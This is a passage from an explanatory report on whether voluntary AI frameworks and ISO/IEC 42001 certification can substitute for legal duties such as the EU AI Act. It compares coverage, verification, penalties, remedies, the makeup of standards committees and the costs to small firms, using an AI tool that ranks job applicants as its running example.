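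Researchers cannot yet repeat the older studies for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report their emissions. No law requires AI companies in general to report comparable figures on harm. There are also too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, and most of the leading ones have signed several of the same commitments. ISO/IEC 42001 would be easier to study because many ordinary companies can seek certification, but researchers would need incident data from companies with and without it.

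## Arguments over replacing legal duties with voluntary frameworks

A government can encourage AI companies to follow voluntary frameworks on top of their legal duties, or it can rely on the frameworks instead of passing a law. Few people object to the first approach. The second is more controversial but common. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that much of global AI policy centres on voluntary action by large companies. Singapore, for example, favours voluntary governance and testing, according to CEPA.

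### What a substitute would have to do

A voluntary document could fully replace a law only if it did five things:

- **Content:** it limits harm to a level that protects the people at risk.
- **Coverage:** it applies to every company that could cause the harm, including those that would rather not join.
- **Verification:** someone outside the company's control checks what the company does.
- **Consequences:** breaking the rules costs a company more than it gains.
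- **Remedies:** a person who is harmed can have the decision corrected or receive compensation.

The table applies these tests to the documents that could govern the applicant-ranking tool. The statute is the EU AI Act, whose rules for hiring software apply from December 2027.

| Test | Company framework | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The company chooses its own limit | The standard sets a procedure, and the company chooses the limit | The company chooses a limit but may have to justify it to an authority |
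| Coverage | The company that wrote it | Firms that apply, within the scope they choose | Every provider that sells such a tool in the EU |
| Verification | Only if the company invites it | An auditor whom the company pays | The provider assesses itself, but authorities can investigate |
| Consequences | None directly | Loss of the certificate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Remedies | None | At most, a complaint to the certifier | A right to complain and to an explanation, but no compensation |

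The statute does best on the five tests, although it fully passes only the coverage test. A rejected applicant who wanted compensation would have to rely on discrimination law. Other statutes do worse, so a legal duty does not guarantee that the tests are met. California's SB 53, for example, covers only the largest developers, leaves most of the content of their duties to them, and allows only the attorney general to seek fines.

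A company could fix some of the weaknesses in its own framework by publishing a strict limit, letting outsiders check it, and offering rejected applicants an appeal. But it cannot make its competitors do the same, so covering the whole industry is the hardest requirement for any voluntary framework to meet.

### The case for relying on voluntary frameworks

Supporters of voluntary frameworks usually argue first that laws can't keep up with technology. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes" such as the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace, while standards gave companies a structure for managing AI risks. US Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Hagemann, Huddleston Skees and Thierer argued in *Soft Law for Hard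 Problems* (2018) that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and that guidance, codes and industry standards are an imperfect but workable alternative.

Companies also know their own models better than anyone else. OpenAI's staff, for example, could rewrite a hacking test as soon as they suspected that Astra had seen the answers. A legislature could not have reacted that quickly and might have kept the old test in force for years.

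Those who favor replacing legal duties with voluntary frameworks point mainly to the EU's delays. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for work that slower competitors could put off. When the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, it cited its commitment to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, which suggests that it shared some of the critics' concerns.

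However, private bodies were writing the late standards that helped cause the postponement. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert who says large technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality management standard. The group says the dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year. The EU's experience is good evidence that detailed technical rules take a long time to agree on, but not that private bodies would write them faster.

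International reach is a better argument for standards than speed. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including writers and users of the standards. The interviewees credited international standards bodies with strong reputations, robust procedures and broad representation. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, so one standard can influence many national laws. Statutes can also affect companies' conduct abroad, since some follow EU rules everywhere to avoid running two systems, but a government cannot count on this.

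A company can rewrite its framework in a week, but a competitor in another country has no reason to adopt it. An international standard can win wide acceptance because many countries negotiate it, which is also why it takes years. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the ISO/IEC process is likely to fall behind AI development. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that established standards bodies handle well-understood problems, while newer, more agile institutions write technical specifications for the latest systems.

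Customer pressure could make voluntary standards effective without a law. In some industries, a few dominant buyers require their suppliers to be certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in many different sectors use the same models and no single group of buyers has as much power. Their interviewees also said adoption of international AI standards was generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Even a powerful buyer might demand the wrong protection. An employer, for example, wants a tool for ranking job applicants that saves time and doesn't lead to lawsuits, and may never learn about the good applicants the tool missed.

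Supporters of voluntary frameworks have a stronger argument when they compare them with current law. Until the Act's high-risk rules apply, certification can give job applicants in Europe at least some indirect protection. That is a good reason to use voluntary frameworks until a law applies, but a weaker reason to replace the law with them.

### The case against relying on them

Competition can make a promise expensive to keep. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend an extra month testing a model. The table gives one developer's profit in millions of dollars, and its rival faces the same choices:

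| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 10 | 5 |
| **Company skips the tests** | 12 | 7 |

The company earns $2 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip them, each earns $7 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if both had tested, and the public gets two poorly tested models. A promise to test doesn't change this result unless breaking it is costly.

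A penalty changes the result if

chance of detection × size of penalty > gain from skipping the tests

Suppose a developer would gain $2 million from a breach. If detection is certain, any penalty above $2 million is enough to deter it. If outsiders discover only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small in either case. The gain and detection rates are hypothetical, but a developer just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold in California's law takes in about $42 million a month, so a month's head start could easily be worth more than the fine.

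Even without a regulator, a breach could cause a scandal that costs a well-known developer more than any fine. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for companies with little reputation to lose and for breaches that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

A second objection is that companies set the standards by which they are judged. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks, select the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. The paper rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as "failing" on four and "strained" on the other two, while it rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medicine as "strained" on only one.

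These ratings are judgements about legitimacy, not measurements of how much harm each system prevents. The paper, published in April 2026, describes self-reporting without external verification as the only form of accountability, but METR and others have since begun working inside two of the laboratories. Its point about who sets the limits still holds, because those evaluators can criticise a company's risk threshold but can't replace it.

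*Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways of governing AI models while they are running, explains that an industry body can bind its members but has no authority over providers that stay out, organisations that run a model on their own servers, or people who modify a model whose weights are public. It also concludes that voluntary governance alone cannot operate the verification methods it studied, because they need a trusted outside party. That conclusion is too strong for voluntary schemes in general, since ISO/IEC certification already uses outside auditors. The problem of non-members is harder to solve. A statute can bind a provider that refuses to join, but it will also be hard to enforce against an anonymous developer abroad.

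Finally, voluntary frameworks give the people they are meant to protect almost no way to enforce them. An applicant whom the tool ranks 150th has no contract with the software company and usually can't sue it for breaking its own policy. If there is a certifier, the applicant could complain to it, and it could examine the company's process but could not order the employer to reconsider the application.

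### Legal duties with standards for the method

Many people take a position between these two, in which the law sets companies' duties to other people and standards describe how to meet them. For the ranking tool, the law would require the supplier to prevent unfair discrimination. A standard would specify how to measure the gap between groups, how many applications to test and what to record. Experts could then update the method without new legislation.

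The EU AI Act follows roughly this model. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it combines public enforcement with industry self-regulation, but relies on self-regulation more heavily than earlier EU product rules typically did. Providers keep considerable discretion over how to interpret their duties.

That discretion is a problem when the law is vague about the required result. The Act requires a provider to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. If neither the law nor the standard sets a limit, the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

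Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that private bodies should not be in charge of standards for digital products that provoke serious political disagreement. They want the European Commission to preside over these standards, in the form of "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

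### Who sits on the standards committees

The middle position depends on standards bodies faithfully turning public duties into technical methods. Critics reply that the companies subject to those duties dominate the committees. The evidence is incomplete because the committee's online platform records which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill the gap by searching LinkedIn and other public pages for people who had worked on JTC 21. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. It also examined national committees that publish their members, which matter because national bodies vote on the drafts:

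| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, people identified online | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18%, including other researchers | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Not given |

The JTC 21 sample is useful, but it relies on people advertising their membership, and the Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200. Company staff may be more likely than academics or trade unionists to mention a standards committee on LinkedIn, which would exaggerate their share.

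The European Commission's account of who takes part in JTC 21 has changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of the participants. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many experts replied or who counted as independent.

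Both sides could be reporting their figures honestly, because much of the difference could come from how they define who works for industry. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independent, 62% of its sample would have been classed as non-corporate. Counting them that way would probably be misleading, because consultants don't have to disclose which clients they represent.

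Even an accurate list would not show all of the influence. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries seemed to have reached a consensus, but all turned out to have the same line manager. Another said that a national committee may officially have dozens of members, but at most five people do the writing.

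Less is known about SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating national bodies, over a third of them from developing countries, along with 26 observers and more than 800 experts. These figures are good evidence of geographical breadth, but a delegate from a small country may work for a multinational.

The available evidence about SC 42's leadership supports the critics. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Huawei vice president chaired the committee. It also identified editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of those editors represented companies. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, and Microsoft later obtained certification to that standard. Microsoft's public comments had also shaped some of NIST's wording.

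The usual reply is that companies have the expertise. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry knowledge, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

This is partly right, since a committee with no experience of building AI could easily write a test that nobody can run. But companies with expertise do not always send their best technical people. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* finds that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with government AI safety institutes. The paper seems to mean the national standards bodies, so some of the individual experts may be better qualified. If governments employ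 people with the right skills, they don't have to depend on companies for all of the expertise.

Expertise also helps with only part of the work. An engineer at the software company can explain why a test on 400 applications gives an uncertain estimate of the gap between men and women, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap the applicants should accept.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best test so far of whether companies get what they want. Despite the push to use it for the AI Act, the Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 developed a separate European standard. The convenor of the working group responsible for that standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. This suggests that a public authority with the power to reject a standard can limit corporate influence, at least when it pays close attention. The European Ombudsman's *How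 the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but called for more openness. However, companies can use ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure customers without any public authority's approval.

### Costs to small firms

Voluntary standards burden small firms, which have to follow the standards their customers expect but have little chance to influence them. Buying the documents is a modest expense. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts the price of the 14 AI standards that ISO had published by summer 2022 at about $2,500. By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40, which would cost roughly $7,000 at the same average price, although few firms need them all.

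Staff time and audits probably cost much more, though CEPA gives no figures for the burden it expects on small suppliers. Good public data on what ISO/IEC 42001 certification costs a ten-person firm would make this debate much easier to settle.

Taking part in drafting is harder still for small firms. Microsoft or IBM can pay several people to follow the meetings, while a small firm might have to send its only machine learning engineer. The EU pays for some representation. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards receives an average of €1.65 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Those grants cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to AI. SC 42 also listed a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small and medium-sized firms in its 2024 plan.

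Voluntary standards can burden small firms as much as binding rules do once large customers demand them, though opponents of regulation often cite small firms as a reason to avoid such rules. A legislature can exempt small firms or simplify their duties, as the EU did for quality management and California did with its revenue threshold, but a purchasing department that wants a certificate from every supplier has less reason to make exceptions.

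### Whether voluntary schemes forestall law

Critics also suspect that companies adopt voluntary frameworks to avoid regulation. The scholar Ben Wagner called this "ethics washing" and argued that much of the debate about AI ethics was really about it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which relies on sources from 2018, quotes this warning and argues that self-regulation should not distract from a possible need for binding law. It also accepts that voluntary principles could help reduce discrimination and inspire lawmakers.

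Some evidence supports the suspicion that voluntary frameworks help to stave off legal duties. In the United States, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023 and again in 2026, and Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. President Trump's administration negotiated the 2026 accord after ordering officials to challenge state AI laws. In Europe, large companies pressed for a standard they already knew over one written for the EU AI Act. A politician who wanted to avoid legislation could cite any of these schemes as proof that the problem was being handled.

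But the timing doesn't prove that the voluntary schemes caused the lack of legislation. Congress has failed to pass laws on many subjects that had no voluntary code, and companies can oppose regulation directly, as xAI did when it sued to block Colorado's act. To show that voluntary commitments delayed a law, a researcher would need stronger evidence, such as lawmakers who changed their votes because of the commitments or internal company documents that state delay as the aim.

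In several places, voluntary documents came before binding law and made that law easier to write. California and New York turned developers' safety frameworks into legal duties, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on similar policies. If companies published frameworks purely to prevent legislation, they failed in all three places.

A narrower and more convincing charge is that voluntary frameworks may influence how demanding a law is. Legislators who start from what companies already do may end up requiring little more. When New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act, for example, they dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and kept mainly the duties to publish a framework and follow it, which the leading developers had already largely promised to do. The lawmakers may have had other reasons, such as wanting to match California, so this case is weak evidence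 at best.

### Disagreements about facts and about who decides

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes:

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether certification reduces harm from AI | Incident data from firms with and without certificates |
| Whether reputation is enough to make companies keep promises | How often outsiders detect a breach, and what it then costs the company |
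| Whether public bodies can update technical rules quickly enough | Comparisons of how long governments and standards bodies take to write similar rules |
| Whether companies control the committees | Members' employers and clients, and records of whose proposals succeeded |
| Whether voluntary standards burden small firms less than laws do | Compliance costs under each, by size of firm |

Evidence cannot settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that the ranking tool selects 7% of men and 3% of women, and that narrowing the gap to two percentage points would make it slightly worse at predicting job performance. The software company might accept the present gap to keep the accuracy, while a rejected applicant might not. More testing would make the figures more precise, but it would not show whose view should prevail.

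Supporters of voluntary frameworks can reasonably say that the company understands the trade-off best and that employers are free to choose another tool. Opponents can reply that applicants bear the risk but have no say in how the company makes the trade-off or which tool the employer chooses. Applicants can at least vote for legislators, although legislators may listen more closely to lobbyists or leave the difficult number unspecified, as the EU did.

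Public bodies can set a numerical threshold. The US four-fifths rule of thumb is crude, but it gives applicants, employers and suppliers the same starting point.
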